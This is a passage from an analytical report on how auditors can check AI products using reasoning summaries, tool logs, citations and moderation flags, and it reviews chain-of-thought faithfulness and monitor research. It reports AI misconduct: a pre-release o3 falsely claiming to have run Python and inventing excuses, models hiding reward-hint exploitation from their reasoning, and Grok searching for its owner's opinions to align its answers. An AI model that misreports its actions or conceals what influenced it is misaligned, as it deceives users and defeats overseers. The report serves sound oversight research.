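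A blank summary can therefore mean that the model didn't reason, that the provider withheld the summary, or that something broke. The billed reasoning token count can show whether there was any reasoning to summarise (the first o3 developer's blank response had used 512 reasoning tokens).

### What a summary can leave out

The main defect of a reasoning summary may be that it makes the reasoning look tidier than it was. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) warn in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* that summarising may remove hedging, backtracking and self-correction, and may add coherence or claims that the raw trace lacked. They did not test this possibility, since their experiments used raw traces.

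Suppose a health chatbot gives a wrong maximum dose. In its raw trace, the model wrote that the limit was probably 40 milligrams, then that it might be 20, then that it couldn't remember whether 20 was for children, and finally that it would go with 40. A summary might reduce this to "recalled the maximum dose of 40 milligrams". An auditor reading the summary would look for the source of a false belief, when the problem was that the product presented a guess as a fact.

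A summary can also mislead by changing the order of steps. A model sometimes writes an answer first and then produces reasons for it. If the summary puts the reasons first, as good prose normally does, the reader will think the model derived the answer from them.

Direct evidence on closed products is scarce, but *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026) found that Claude's hidden reasoning on competition mathematics problems was several times longer than the displayed summaries. One summary included only closing remarks about how to format the answer.

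This is a serious problem for studies that use summaries to score a model's honesty. Such studies typically count how often a model admits that something influenced its answer. Let *m* be the share of raw traces with an admission, *k* the chance that the summary keeps it, and *a* the chance that the summary contains an admission the trace lacked. The share that the researcher sees is

$$s = k\,m + a\,(1-m)$$

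Suppose summaries never invent admissions, so *a* is zero. If a model admits the influence in 80% of its traces and its summariser keeps half of those admissions, the model scores 40%. A model that admits the influence in only 50% of its traces gets the same score if its summariser keeps 80% of the admissions. The researcher would rate the two models as equally honest. The researcher can't estimate *k* without raw traces, and the provider can change *k* at any time by rewriting the summariser's prompt.

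### How often models mention what influenced them

Researchers mostly measure faithfulness itself on models that return the full trace. They usually ask a model a multiple-choice question, then repeat the question with a hint towards a wrong option, such as a note that a professor favours C. If the model switches to C, the hint presumably caused the switch, and the researchers check whether the model mentions the hint in its reasoning.

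*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) reported the figures that later papers usually quote. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of such cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Customers could still read Claude 3.7 Sonnet's full reasoning. Repeating the test on a newer Claude through the ordinary API would mean scoring summaries, and a lower result might be due to the summaries rather than the model.

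*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports a similar test of 12 reasoning models, nearly all with downloadable weights, using 498 questions and several kinds of hint. The models switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 runs. The share of those runs in which the model acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's family and training predicted this share better than its size did.

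A keyword search in the same study found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the reasoning traces but only 28.6% of the final answers. Young interprets the difference as models suppressing what they had recognised. That interpretation may be too strong, since an answer is shorter than a trace and few people want it to list every influence. Either way, an auditor with only the answers would have missed most of the acknowledgements.

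The scores also depend on the scoring method. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) applied three methods to the same 10,276 cases. Searching for set phrases gave an overall faithfulness rate of 74.4%. Passing the cases without a match to a panel of three language models raised it to 82.6%. The rate was 69.7% when Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the model treated the hint as a reason for its answer.

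The methods diverged most on sycophancy hints, which suggest the answer that someone else prefers. The search with the panel classified 97.3% of these cases as faithful, while Claude Sonnet 4 classified only 53.9% as faithful. Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of the 12 models by one method and seventh by the other. DeepSeek-R1, known for its 39% score in the earlier study, scored 94.8% and 74.8% by these methods, although the model version and the prompts also differed from that study. Published faithfulness scores are therefore comparable only if the same method produced them.

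Most hint tests put the hint in the user's message, but a product with search, email or memory gets much of its information through tools. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) tested whether the hint's location matters. They wrote 100 scenarios, including a county board's vote on resettling Afghan refugees, and gave 15 open-weight models a hint about the user's preference. The hint appeared either in the user's message or in a tool's result, and it was either a plain description or raw material, such as emails and browsing history, from which the model had to infer the preference.

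They set a stricter standard than a mention of the clue. The model had to write that it was tailoring its answer to the preference. From this they calculated how often an answer followed the preference with no such statement in the trace:

$$\mathrm{UAR} = \mathrm{CFR}\,(1-\mathrm{VCR})$$

CFR is the share of answers that follow the preference, and VCR is the share of those answers for which the model wrote that it was tailoring. If CFR is 50% and VCR is 30%, then 35% of all answers follow the preference without the model having written that it was tailoring.

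All 15 models disclosed tailoring less often when the clue came through a tool than when it came in a message, and less often when they had to infer the preference. The difference between message and tool ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning did not reliably eliminate this difference.

In some of these silent cases, the clue may not have influenced the answer. Each scenario had two sides, and only 43% to 58% of answers across the four conditions followed the clue, so a model could often have matched the preference by coincidence. Gema and colleagues reduced this risk by keeping only scenarios in which the model took no firm side without the clue. But if clues from tools influenced the models less, that could explain part of the difference. Even a much smaller gap would matter for the news product,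 where an improper influence would probably come from a search result rather than the user's message.

### Faithful to the computation, useful to a monitor

A model that mentions a hint has shown that the hint is in its text, but not how the hint affected its computation. Li and colleagues think researchers too often slide from one kind of claim about reasoning text to another, and they separate four properties:

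- Reasoning visibility: an observer can read some reasoning text.
- Mechanistic faithfulness: the text reflects the internal computation that produced the output.
- Behavioural monitorability: a particular monitor, human or automated, detects a particular behaviour more accurately than a simple baseline does on new cases.
- Mechanistic localisability: researchers can find a compact part of the model that controls the behaviour.

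Their claim is that evidence for one does not establish another, and they support it with two case studies.

Li and colleagues had the model DeepSeek-14B look for security flaws in 200 pieces of code. They then trained simple classifiers, or probes, to detect from the model's activations whether its analysis contained steps such as identifying a vulnerability. The probes worked well, but so did classifiers given only the text. The probes might therefore have detected only that the model was processing its own text, which the researchers had fed back to it.

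In a better test, the researchers interfered with the activations. They took the direction that the probe associated with identifying a vulnerability and held it at its average value while the model worked. The verdict changed in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 when they did the same to random directions. This is modest evidence that the stated step played a part in the answer. The result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.051), and the researchers could read both verdicts in only 36 of the 59 cases.

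Then a jury of three OpenAI models graded 59 of the analyses as correct, partially correct or incorrect. The jury had the code, the reasoning trace, the model's answer and a reference answer. It matched the human grade 42% of the time, less often than if it had graded every analysis as correct (53%).

In one case, DeepSeek-14B claimed that null characters inside a string would make a program reserve too little memory and then overflow it. The overflow can't happen, because the function that measures the string and the functions that copy it all stop at the same null character. The jury accepted the analysis as correct, but a human expert with the same material rejected it. In general, the expert agreed moderately with the original human grades, while the jury barely agreed with them.

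The 42% is a poor guide to how good AI monitors are, because Li and colleagues deliberately filled the test with cases that monitors tend to get wrong. On the simpler question of whether an analysis was fully correct, the jury scored 66% against a baseline of 53%, a difference that could be due to chance. A jury with models from three companies reached 71%, although Google's model returned a usable vote on only 15 of the 59. The 42% does support the narrower point that a monitor can fail even when it has all the relevant information, so its failure doesn't prove that the trace is unfaithful.

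In the other case study, DeepSeek-14B answered 398 multiple-choice questions with and without a note that a Stanford professor favoured a particular wrong option. With the note, it chose the professor's option 112 times, including on 48 questions it had answered correctly without the note. GPT-5.4, acting as monitor, correctly sorted all 22 selected cases into changed and unchanged answers, but this did not establish whether the traces were faithful. Seven attempts to find the part of the model responsible for the deference all failed.

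It also didn't establish whether the traces were useful. GPT-5.4 had the answer key, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that a rule based only on the final answer would have done equally well.

One proposal is for researchers to attach a "licensing statement" to any claim about oversight through reasoning text. The statement would name the property claimed and the kind of text examined, then mark each link between the model's computation, the trace, the output and the monitor as supported, unsupported or assumed. A conclusion is licensed if every link it needs has support, conditionally licensed if some are only assumed, and not licensed if any tested link lacks support.

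In one example, a university audits a tutoring assistant for deference to authority. On the evidence above, the university can use the monitor to flag answers swayed by authority in similar cases, but it should not present the trace to students as an account of how the assistant reached its answer.

The permission to flag answers has limited use, because a university with the answer key needs neither the monitor nor the trace. The full statement records that the trace added nothing, but the short version includes only that the monitor got 22 out of 22 and beat its baseline. The standard would work better if it required a comparison with a monitor that hadn't seen the trace. For a closed product, the statement would also need to link the raw trace to the summary, and most external auditors would have to mark that link "assumed".

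### What a raw trace can establish

Some audit questions can be answered even if a model's reasoning trace doesn't faithfully show how it reached its answer. For example, an auditor can compare the trace with the answer to see whether the model left out a subject it had written about in its reasoning. Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025) audited the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 this way in *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*.

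Qiu and colleagues collected 646 topics from China Digital Times, a news organisation that archives censored material. Chinese authorities had suppressed at least one article on each topic. In February and March 2025, the researchers asked DeepSeek-R1 through its API, almost always in Chinese, to comment on each topic as a social issue in China. They used another 20 topics unrelated to China, such as the 2023 Maui wildfires, as a baseline.

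Twelve of the 646 topics produced neither reasoning nor an answer. Four of these returned the error message "Content Exists Risk" and eight came back blank. For the others, the researchers calculated a relevance score:

$$\text{Relevance} = 100 \times \frac{\text{topic words that appear in the answer}}{\text{topic words that appear in the trace}}$$

If a topic had four words, and the model used all four in its reasoning but only one in its answer, the score would be 25. The score was zero for 72 of the 646 topics (11.1%), meaning the model used words from the topic in its reasoning but none of them in its answer. Most of the 72 concerned criticism of the government or its leaders, or calls for collective action. No baseline topic scored zero.

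The reasoning traces make it unlikely that the model misunderstood the question, because it had just been writing about the topic. An auditor who saw only the 72 evasive answers might have thought that it had misunderstood. The traces don't show what removed the topic from the answers. DeepSeek could have trained the model to give safe answers, or a separate filter could have intervened after the reasoning. Qiu and colleagues tried to learn which was mainly responsible, but their comparison can't show which.

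The baseline is also too small to be strong evidence. Even if harmless topics failed at the same rate of 11.1%, a sample of 20 would contain no failures about 9% of the time (0.889 to the power of 20). The relevance scores as a whole were significantly lower for the sensitive topics, which is better evidence. But every baseline topic was foreign, so the audit can't distinguish the effect of political sensitivity from the effect of a topic being Chinese.

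A second part of the audit is weaker. To estimate what DeepSeek-R1 would have answered without suppression, the researchers gave its reasoning to another model, DeepSeek-V3, and treated the reply as the "expected" answer. The expected answers often contained words such as "government" and "transparency" that the real ones lacked. But the most common missing word on both lists was one that means "review" or "comment", followed closely by "dimension" and "objective". A model given someone else's reasoning without a question might well review it, and would use those words. The 72 zero scores don't depend on this step.

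The method does not work for products that show only summaries. The denominator would count only the topic words that the summariser kept. If a protest disappeared from both the summary and the answer, the score would be zero divided by zero and the case would drop out of the data, even though it might be the most thorough suppression. Summaries also paraphrase, so a search for "protest" would miss "unrest". A topic that appeared in the summary but not in the answer would still be suspicious, and an auditor could report such cases, but their number would depend on the audited company's own summariser.

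### Whether an imperfect trace still helps

Researchers who want to use reasoning text for oversight generally accept that it is incomplete. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) argue, by Young's account, that a trace is informative if it correlates with the behaviour the monitor is meant to catch, even if it doesn't mirror the computation.

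A related argument is that models can't leave everything out of their written reasoning, because on hard tasks they need the written steps to reach the answer. *When Chain of Thought Is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (Emmons, Jenner and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes reasoning text that rationalises an answer from reasoning text that does part of the computation. The planted hints mostly test the first kind. A model can follow a hint that a professor favours option C without writing anything down, but planning a long and complicated fraud without written steps would be much harder.

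The hint experiments also offer some support. According to Claude Sonnet 4's count, the models in Young's study acknowledged hints involving unethical information 79.4% of the time and hints about how to satisfy an automatic grader 77.7% of the time, compared with 35.5% for hints that appealed to consistency. Young also cites work by Cornish and Rogers on logic puzzles, in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints and fewer than 2% of helpful ones. If this pattern is general, models are most likely to acknowledge the influences that auditors most want to find.

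However, there is evidence against it. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, models learned during further training to exploit hints for reward, the sort of misbehaviour that monitoring is supposed to catch, but this appeared in their reasoning less than 2% of the time. Gema and colleagues also tested whether the trace helped two automated monitors detect that a model had adopted a user's preference. It helped the older monitor, GPT-4o-mini, wherever the clue came from, but gave GPT-5.6-Luna a detectable advantage only when the clue was in the user's message.

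Li and colleagues accept that imperfect traces can be useful, but want that usefulness demonstrated for a named monitor and task. That standard seems right, and some uses of a trace meet it more easily than others. If a model writes that it will fake a test result and then fakes it, the passage is good evidence whatever else the model left out. If the trace contains nothing suspicious, the auditor has learned much less. Summaries make even the incriminating passage harder to find. OpenAI's models may generate tens of thousands of reasoning tokens for one request, and a summariser can easily drop an admission of cheating that may be only one sentence long.

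## Tool logs: searches, sources and actions

A reasoning trace may mention a search, but separate software has to run the search and can record it in a tool log. If the model runs code, a full log entry includes the program, what it printed and whether it crashed. An auditor of the news product could use the log to check whether the product ever searched for coverage of a strike, which can't be confirmed from the reasoning text alone. How much the auditor can trust the log depends mainly on whose computer ran the search.

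### Client-side and server-side tools

A model can't run a tool by itself, so it generates a structured request, such as a search for "rail strike", and a program acts on it. If the tool is client-side, the API customer's program runs the search, sends the result back to the model and can save both the request and the result. If the tool is server-side, the provider runs the search on its own machines. Anthropic's *Server tools* explains that customers see the call and its result in the response but don't handle the execution. xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, draws the same distinction between its built-in tools and functions that customers define.

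If the newspaper's news product lets the model search the paper's archive through a client-side tool, the newspaper has a first-hand record of every query and every article it sent to the model, and it can run the same query again. If the product uses the model company's web search instead, the newspaper has only that company's report of what ran and what came back, with no record of its own to check whether the report leaves out a search.

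An outside auditor has to trust the newspaper as well, since the newspaper could remove entries from its log before handing it over. The auditor could avoid relying on the newspaper by opening an API account and supplying their own search tool, which would show exactly what the model received. But that tool would differ from the one the public uses, so the findings might not apply to the product.

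### What providers return

The table shows what four companies' current API documentation offers customers who use server-side web search.

| Provider | Queries | Pages found but not cited | Text of the pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Usually | On request | None documented |
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Encrypted, except short extracts from cited pages |
| Google | Yes | None documented | None documented |
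| xAI | Yes | Yes | On request, according to one of two conflicting pages |

OpenAI records three kinds of action: searching, opening a page and looking for something within a page. It warns that a search record "usually (but not always)" includes the queries. Customers who want every web address the model consulted must request a separate list, which is often longer than the list of citations.

Anthropic's *Web search tool* returns the address and title of each result. The page content is encrypted, so customers can send it back to Claude in a later request but can't read it, apart from an extract of up to 150 characters for each citation. In newer versions, Claude can write code that filters the results before it reads them, so a page in the log may have reached the model only in part or not at all. Customers can also set the API to leave those filtered results out of the response. A newspaper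 that did this to simplify its software would have no record of them to give an auditor later.

Google's published example of a Gemini response includes the search queries and, with the answer, the cited pages. The entry for the search result contains only a widget of suggested searches. The customer could not tell from this record whether Gemini also read pages it didn't cite.

xAI's *Citations* promises a list of every source Grok encountered, whether or not the answer uses it. The company's documentation is inconsistent about the rest. xAI's *Tool Usage Details* states that the API does not return what server-side tools found, while xAI's *Streaming & Synchronous Requests* states that customers can opt in to receive it. xAI last updated both pages on 10 October 2026.

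Records of code execution are generally fuller, but they can disappear. Anthropic's *Code execution tool* returns each command, its printed output, error messages and a number showing whether it succeeded. It returns files only if Claude saved them in a particular folder. OpenAI's *Code Interpreter* runs code in a temporary virtual machine and permanently discards the data after 20 minutes without use, so OpenAI advises customers to keep their own copies. In *BUG*, a 2025 thread on OpenAI's forum, a developer found that the code's output came back empty unless the request asked for it. The code itself can also be missing, according to *Class ResponseCodeInterpreterToolCall*, a reference page for one of OpenAI's programming libraries. An auditor who arrives a week after an incident therefore depends on the settings the customer chose and the data they saved.

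An auditor who has a page's address may still not have the text the model read, because the page may have changed since. OpenAI also lets customers restrict a search to stored copies, which may already differ from the live page when the model reads them.

### Grok's searches for Elon Musk

In July 2025, users of xAI's new model Grok 4 noticed that it sometimes looked up the opinions of Elon Musk, the company's owner, before answering a controversial question. Simon Willison, an independent AI researcher, paid for an account to check. He asked Grok which side it supported in the conflict between Israel and Palestine, and asked for a one-word answer (Willison, 2025, *Grok*). On the first attempt, Grok displayed a web search for Musk's stance, then a search of the social network X for posts from Musk's account containing "Israel", "Palestine", "Gaza" or "Hamas". The searches returned 10 web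 pages and 19 posts, and Grok answered "Israel".

Willison had heard about the behaviour from the computer scientist Jeremy Howard, who counted the citations in another run and reported that 54 of the 64 were about Musk.

Willison found no instruction in the system prompt that would explain the searches. When asked for the prompt, Grok returned text that told it to look for sources representing all sides of a controversial question. Neither this text nor Grok's description of its search tool mentioned Musk. Willison's best guess was that Grok identified itself as built by xAI and Musk as xAI's owner, so it searched for Musk's views when a user asked for its opinion. Changing "who do you support" to "who should one support" produced a long answer with a table of arguments for both sides.

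xAI soon gave a similar explanation. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) reports that by 13 July the company had added a comment to the system prompt promising a fix to the underlying model. On 15 July, in a statement that Willison reproduces, xAI wrote that Grok reasoned that it had no opinions as an AI and then searched for what xAI or Musk had said, in order to align itself with the company. xAI added an instruction that answers must not come from the stated beliefs of "past Grok, Elon Musk, or xAI" and put the change on GitHub, a public site for sharing code.

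The log showed that Grok had searched for Musk's posts during these conversations. The searches ran on xAI's servers, so outsiders had only the company's record of them. But xAI had no obvious reason to invent such an embarrassing record, and it later confirmed the behaviour.

The log did not establish why Grok ran the search, since a hidden instruction, a habit from training or an inference about its owner could each have produced the same query. Grok's displayed reasoning mentioned Musk's influence, but reasoning text may not reflect the actual cause of a model's behavior. The evidence against a hidden instruction was also weaker than it looked, because Willison had obtained the prompt from Grok itself. Counting the searches before and after xAI's change would have shown whether the new instruction worked, but not which explanation was right, since an explicit instruction might override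 any of these causes.

A few logs also could not show how often this happened. With one success in one attempt, the usual 95% interval for the true rate extends down to 2.5%. People are also more likely to share surprising runs. Willison mentions a user whose Grok searched for its own earlier statements, found no recent posts, then turned to the web and answered "Palestine". Howard's figure of 54 out of 64 counts citations in a single answer, so it can't be used to estimate how many answers involved a search for Musk.

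It was also unclear which users and topics this affected. Willison had a paid account, and free users or API customers might have seen something else. The Decoder reports similar searches in response to questions about abortion, the First Amendment and immigration, but none when someone asked for the best type of mango. These examples suggest the behaviour depended on the topic, though they are too few to show exactly which topics triggered it.

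The log was still very useful. Without it, a reader would have seen "Israel" in one conversation and "Palestine" in another, and might have attributed the difference to chance. The displayed query gave outsiders something specific to reproduce, and xAI changed the product within days.

### When a model describes its own actions

A model's own account of what it did is a bad substitute for a missing log, as Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, showed in April 2025. It investigated a pre-release version of OpenAI's reasoning model o3. The model had no tools in these tests and so could not run code, but its responses often included false claims that it had.

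In one conversation, a user asked o3 for a random prime number. It gave one and claimed to have checked it with a Python program, but the number was divisible by 3. When the user pointed this out, o3 attributed the mistake to a copying error and claimed it had already closed the program, so the real prime was gone. In dozens of other conversations, it claimed to have done calculations on a laptop outside ChatGPT.

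Transluce suggested several possible causes. The model may have learned to use tools in training and continued to describe using them when it had none. It also had no access to its reasoning from earlier turns, so it may have had to make up a plausible method when a user asked how it had reached an earlier answer.

The researchers could tell that the claims were false because the model had no way to do what it described. Users of the released o3 could not draw the same conclusion, because OpenAI lists web browsing and Python among its tools. A statement such as "I checked this in Python" could be true there, and its wording does not show whether it is.

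A log entry is better evidence that code ran than the model's claim is, because the software that runs the code normally creates an entry only when it receives code to run. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model runs code for half of its answers. It claims to have run code in 95% of the cases where it did and 40% of the cases where it didn't. The claim then raises the probability that code ran from 50% to about 70%. If log entries appear in 99% of the cases where code ran and 0.1% of the others, an entry raises the probability to 99.9%.

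This advantage disappears if the model or a person can write the entries. The transcripts in the Hugging Face case of 2026, for example, included falsified tool calls. A missing entry is also weaker evidence than a recorded one, particularly for server-side tools, because the provider may have left it out.

### Checking citations against their sources

Even a perfect log of searches doesn't show that an answer agrees with the pages it cites. Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *DeepTRACE*, tested for this agreement in nine versions of public AI search products, including both ordinary AI search engines and "deep research" modes, which search repeatedly and write a long report. Of the 303 test questions, 168 concerned debates such as whether alternative energy can replace fossil fuels, and experts in fields such as medicine and meteorology contributed the other 135.

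Because the APIs did not return everything the researchers needed, they used automated browsers to collect 2,727 answers from the public websites. GPT-5 split each answer into statements and judged whether each listed source supported each statement, which took about 80,000 judgments. The researchers then calculated two scores:

$$\text{Citation accuracy} = \frac{\text{citations whose source supports the statement}}{\text{all citations}}$$

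$$\text{Citation thoroughness} = \frac{\text{citations whose source supports the statement}}{\text{all pairs of a statement and a source that supports it}}$$

In the paper's example, four of an answer's seven citations are accurate, so its citation accuracy is 57%. There are ten instances of a source supporting a statement in the answer, and the accurate citations cover four of them, so its thoroughness is 40%. Accuracy matters more to an auditor, because a product can lose points on thoroughness by citing one good source for a statement that three sources support.

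The table gives average results from August 2025 for five deep research modes and GPT-5's ordinary web search. A relevant statement counts as "unsupported" if none of the listed sources supported it, though it could still be true.

| Product | Sources listed | Sources never cited | Relevant statements unsupported | Citation accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, deep research | 18.3 | 0.0% | 12.5% | 79.1% |
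| GPT-5, web search | 13.5 | 51.7% | 58.9% | 31.4% |
| YouChat, deep research | 57.2 | 66.3% | 74.6% | 72.3% |
| Perplexity, deep research | 7.7 | 57.5% | 97.5% | 58.0% |
| Copilot, Think Deeper | 3.6 | 32.6% | 90.2% | 62.1% |
| Gemini, deep research | 33.2 | 14.5% | 53.6% | 50.3% |

YouChat listed by far the most sources, but most of them did not appear in its answers, and three-quarters of its relevant statements were unsupported. A long source list can therefore make an answer look better researched than it is. The audit's three ordinary search engines, from Perplexity, You.com and Microsoft's Bing, had citation accuracies of 40% to 68%.

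Some of these figures are hard to believe. A Perplexity report had about 30 statements on average, of which about seven were relevant. If 97.5% of the relevant ones lacked support, a typical report had less than one supported relevant statement. Yet it had about six citations, of which 58% were accurate. Both can be true only if most of the accurate citations belonged to statements that GPT-5 had classed as irrelevant, or if reports varied widely.

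The researchers also excluded about 15% of the cited pages because they couldn't read them, often due to paywalls. A statement that relied on one of those pages would probably have counted as unsupported. In a check of 100 judgments, GPT-5's verdicts correlated only moderately (0.62) with those of human annotators. GPT-5 graded its own reports as well as its competitors', though it gave GPT-5's web search the lowest accuracy in the table.

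Human judges have found problems too. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, journalists from 22 public broadcasters assessed how ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity answered questions about the news. They found serious sourcing problems in 31% of the answers, according to DW, a German broadcaster that took part.

Later audits show how much the results depend on the questions and the method. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) checked 98,020 claims in the AI summaries above Google's search results and found that the cited pages clearly supported 84.6% of them. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) examined the same product's answers to medical questions and found support for 47.1% of the 12,175 statements it could score. Another 4,996 factual statements had no citation. The two audits used different software to judge support,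 so the gap doesn't prove that Google's medical answers are worse.

More searching may not make an AI product's citations more reliable. For *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) built a research agent that let them limit how many tool calls a model could make. As they raised the limit from 2 to 150, the share of cited claims that passed a fact check fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. Over 92% of links still worked and led to a page on the right subject, so someone who only glanced at the linked pages would have noticed little wrong. Part of the decline may come from the scoring. If a passage ended with a citation, the software applied that citation to every uncited sentence before it, including sentences it may not have been meant to support.

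*From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026) argues that research agents should link each important claim to its evidence, because a log of actions often doesn't show which source supports which claim. Anthropic's 150-character extracts partly do this by letting an auditor see which passage a citation refers to, though a short extract can easily omit a sentence that qualifies the passage.

### What a citation list leaves out

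A citation list contains the pages that a product credits, but the model may have read many others. *The Attribution Crisis in LLM Search Results* (Strauss, Yang and colleagues, 2025) measured this gap in 13,929 answers by subtracting the number of websites cited in each answer from the number in its search log. The answers came from LMArena, a site where people compare AI models, through AI companies' APIs in March and April 2025.

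Perplexity's Sonar models visited a median of ten sites and cited five. Gemini visited four and cited none. OpenAI's GPT-4o models appeared to visit two and cite two. Strauss and colleagues doubt that GPT-4o cited every site it visited, because 7% of the pages it cited were missing from its log. They suspect that OpenAI had trimmed the log to little more than the pages in the answer, although the model could also have recalled some addresses from training.

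If logs omit some of the sources a model reads, counting the logged sources it doesn't cite favors providers with incomplete logs. A model that reads twelve sites, cites two and logs only those two has a gap of zero, while one that reads ten, logs all ten and cites five has a gap of five, even though it credits a larger share of its sources. OpenAI now describes the source list that customers can request as complete. An auditor can disprove this by finding a cited page that isn't on the list, but a list that contains every cited page could still omit pages the model read and didn't cite.

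The Gemini result may partly reflect the counting method. Strauss and colleagues found no citations in 92% of Gemini's answers, but they counted only links and numbered references within the text. Google's API now returns citations as separate data attached to the text. If it did something similar in 2025, they would have missed citations that an app could have displayed.

Without the queries, an auditor also can't tell how a source got into the citation list. Grok's query showed that it had searched for posts from Musk's account. If Grok had shown only its citations, those posts might have looked like popular results of a general search about Israel and Palestine. A citation list also omits searches that find nothing, so the run in which Grok looked for its own past posts on X would have appeared to begin with news sites.

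## Moderation flags and blocked content

Unlike a tool log, which records whether a search ran, a moderation flag records the label that a second model, the safety classifier, assigned to a piece of text or an image. That label can be wrong even if it was recorded accurately, so flag counts reflect the classifier's behavior as well as the content.

### From scores to flags

A safety classifier takes text or an image and returns a score for each category of harm. OpenAI's *Moderation*, the guide to a free classifier for outside developers, lists 13 categories, including harassment, self-harm and graphic violence. Each score runs from 0 to 1 and gives the classifier's confidence that the content belongs in the category. A cut-off, called the threshold, then turns each score into a yes or a no.

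In the guide's example, the classifier scores a single frame from a war film 0.86 for violence and 0.38 for graphic violence, and flags it only for violence. The flag is correct because the frame shows violence, but a site for film fans would have no reason to remove the frame. OpenAI advises developers to treat scores as signals for their own policies, not as automatic decisions to block. It also warns that the classifier can flag a chatbot's refusal if the refusal discusses the harmful subject.

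A confidence score doesn't measure severity. A mild insult might score 0.99 for harassment while a veiled death threat scores 0.3. Microsoft's Azure service and Google's Gemini API have used coarser labels, but Azure has graded the severity of content, from safe to high, while Gemini has graded the probability of harm, from negligible to high. An auditor who counted both companies' "high" results together would be mixing severity with probability.

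A low score can also mean that the classifier did not assess the content for that category. OpenAI's classifier checks only text for hate and harassment, and returns zero for those categories if a developer sends an image alone. Someone who sent it only images to check an image generator for racist pictures would therefore get zero for hate and harassment every time. If the moderation step fails, the API returns an error instead of scores, and a program that doesn't handle the error properly could record it as "no flag".

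Whether content is flagged depends on the threshold as much as on the scores. While building a classifier for DALL·E 3, OpenAI used a Microsoft service to clean up the classifier's training images. It found the service's ready-made yes-or-no verdict unreliable for this, so its staff checked 1,024 images by hand and chose their own threshold. OpenAI warns developers in its moderation guide that they may also need to adjust their thresholds, because it plans to keep upgrading the moderation model and old thresholds may stop working.

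### Which filter blocked the request

A refusal in a chat window rarely shows which filter caused it. In ChatGPT's original DALL·E 3 setup, GPT-4 could refuse to write a prompt, a classifier could flag the user's message, a blocklist could catch a forbidden word, or an image classifier could reject the finished picture. Blocked requests also leave gaps in audits run through the API, such as the 152 prompts missing from Urman and colleagues' DALL·E 3 sample.

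An auditor can't establish which filter blocked a request by sending it to OpenAI's public moderation endpoint, because the product may use a different classifier. OpenAI built a separate classifier for DALL·E 3's images, and it now offers approved organisations another for detecting images of child sexual abuse. Even if the product uses the public model, it may apply a different threshold. Outside testers tried DALL·E 3 through both the API and ChatGPT before its launch, and OpenAI noted that the two sometimes had different safeguards and could give different results.

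A flag on a prompt is also weak evidence of what the picture shows. OpenAI first trained its image classifier on the assumption that flagged prompts produced unsafe pictures, then found that many of the labels were wrong because such prompts could produce harmless ones. Unflagged prompts can also produce unsafe pictures. For example, a user who wants gore can ask for "red liquid", which a classifier that checks only the prompt may not flag.

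### What a count of flags means

Suppose people send a product a million messages, of which 0.1% are harmful. The product's moderation classifier catches 90% of the harmful messages and wrongly flags 1% of the rest.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Harmless | 9,990 | 989,010 | 999,000 |
| Total | 10,890 | 989,110 | 1,000,000 |

Only 900 of the 10,890 flags, or 8.3%, are correct. The classifier makes few mistakes per message, but there are so many harmless messages that the mistakes swamp the correct flags. In general, if *p* is the share of messages that are harmful, *r* the share of those that the classifier catches, and *f* the share of harmless messages it wrongly flags, then

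$$\text{share of flags that are correct} = \frac{p\,r}{p\,r + (1-p)\,f}$$

A journalist who reported all 10,890 flags as harmful messages would overstate the true number, 1,000, almost elevenfold. Changes in the number of flags can also mislead. If the number of harmful messages doubled to 2,000, flags would rise only 8%, to 11,780. If the provider instead raised the threshold, so that the classifier caught 60% of harmful messages and wrongly flagged 0.1% of the others, flags would drop 85%, to 1,599, even though the messages were the same. An auditor who knows both error rates can estimate the true number of harmful messages, but providers seldom publish those rates for a live product.

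Accuracy is a poor measure here because a classifier that never flagged anything would be right about 99.9% of these messages. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) uses a stricter measure, the area under the precision-recall curve, which is high when a classifier catches harmful text without flagging much harmless text. A perfect score is 1. OpenAI's model scored 0.95 for sexual content, 0.84 for self-harm, 0.67 for instructions on self-harm and 0.64 for threatening harassment.

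Those scores summarise performance across all thresholds, so they don't show the error rates at the threshold in use. They also depend on how common harmful text was in the test data. OpenAI published the document in June 2026, but the evaluations date from September 2024 and the scores cover only text.

### Whose speech classifiers get wrong

Error rates also differ between groups of people. In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) tested five commercial classifiers from Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Google's subsidiary Jigsaw, whose service is called Perspective. Between March and August 2024 they sent more than five million queries from four collections of English text already labelled as hateful or harmless. The table gives error rates for two of the collections: Civil Comments, which contains longer and more explicit comments, and the Social Bias Inference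 Corpus (SBIC), which focuses on implied hatred and stereotypes.

| Service | Civil Comments: harmless text flagged | Civil Comments: hateful text missed | SBIC: harmless text flagged | SBIC: hateful text missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 7.5% | 8.1% | 12.9% | 25.1% |
| Google | 58.4% | 1.8% | 50.3% | 22.4% |
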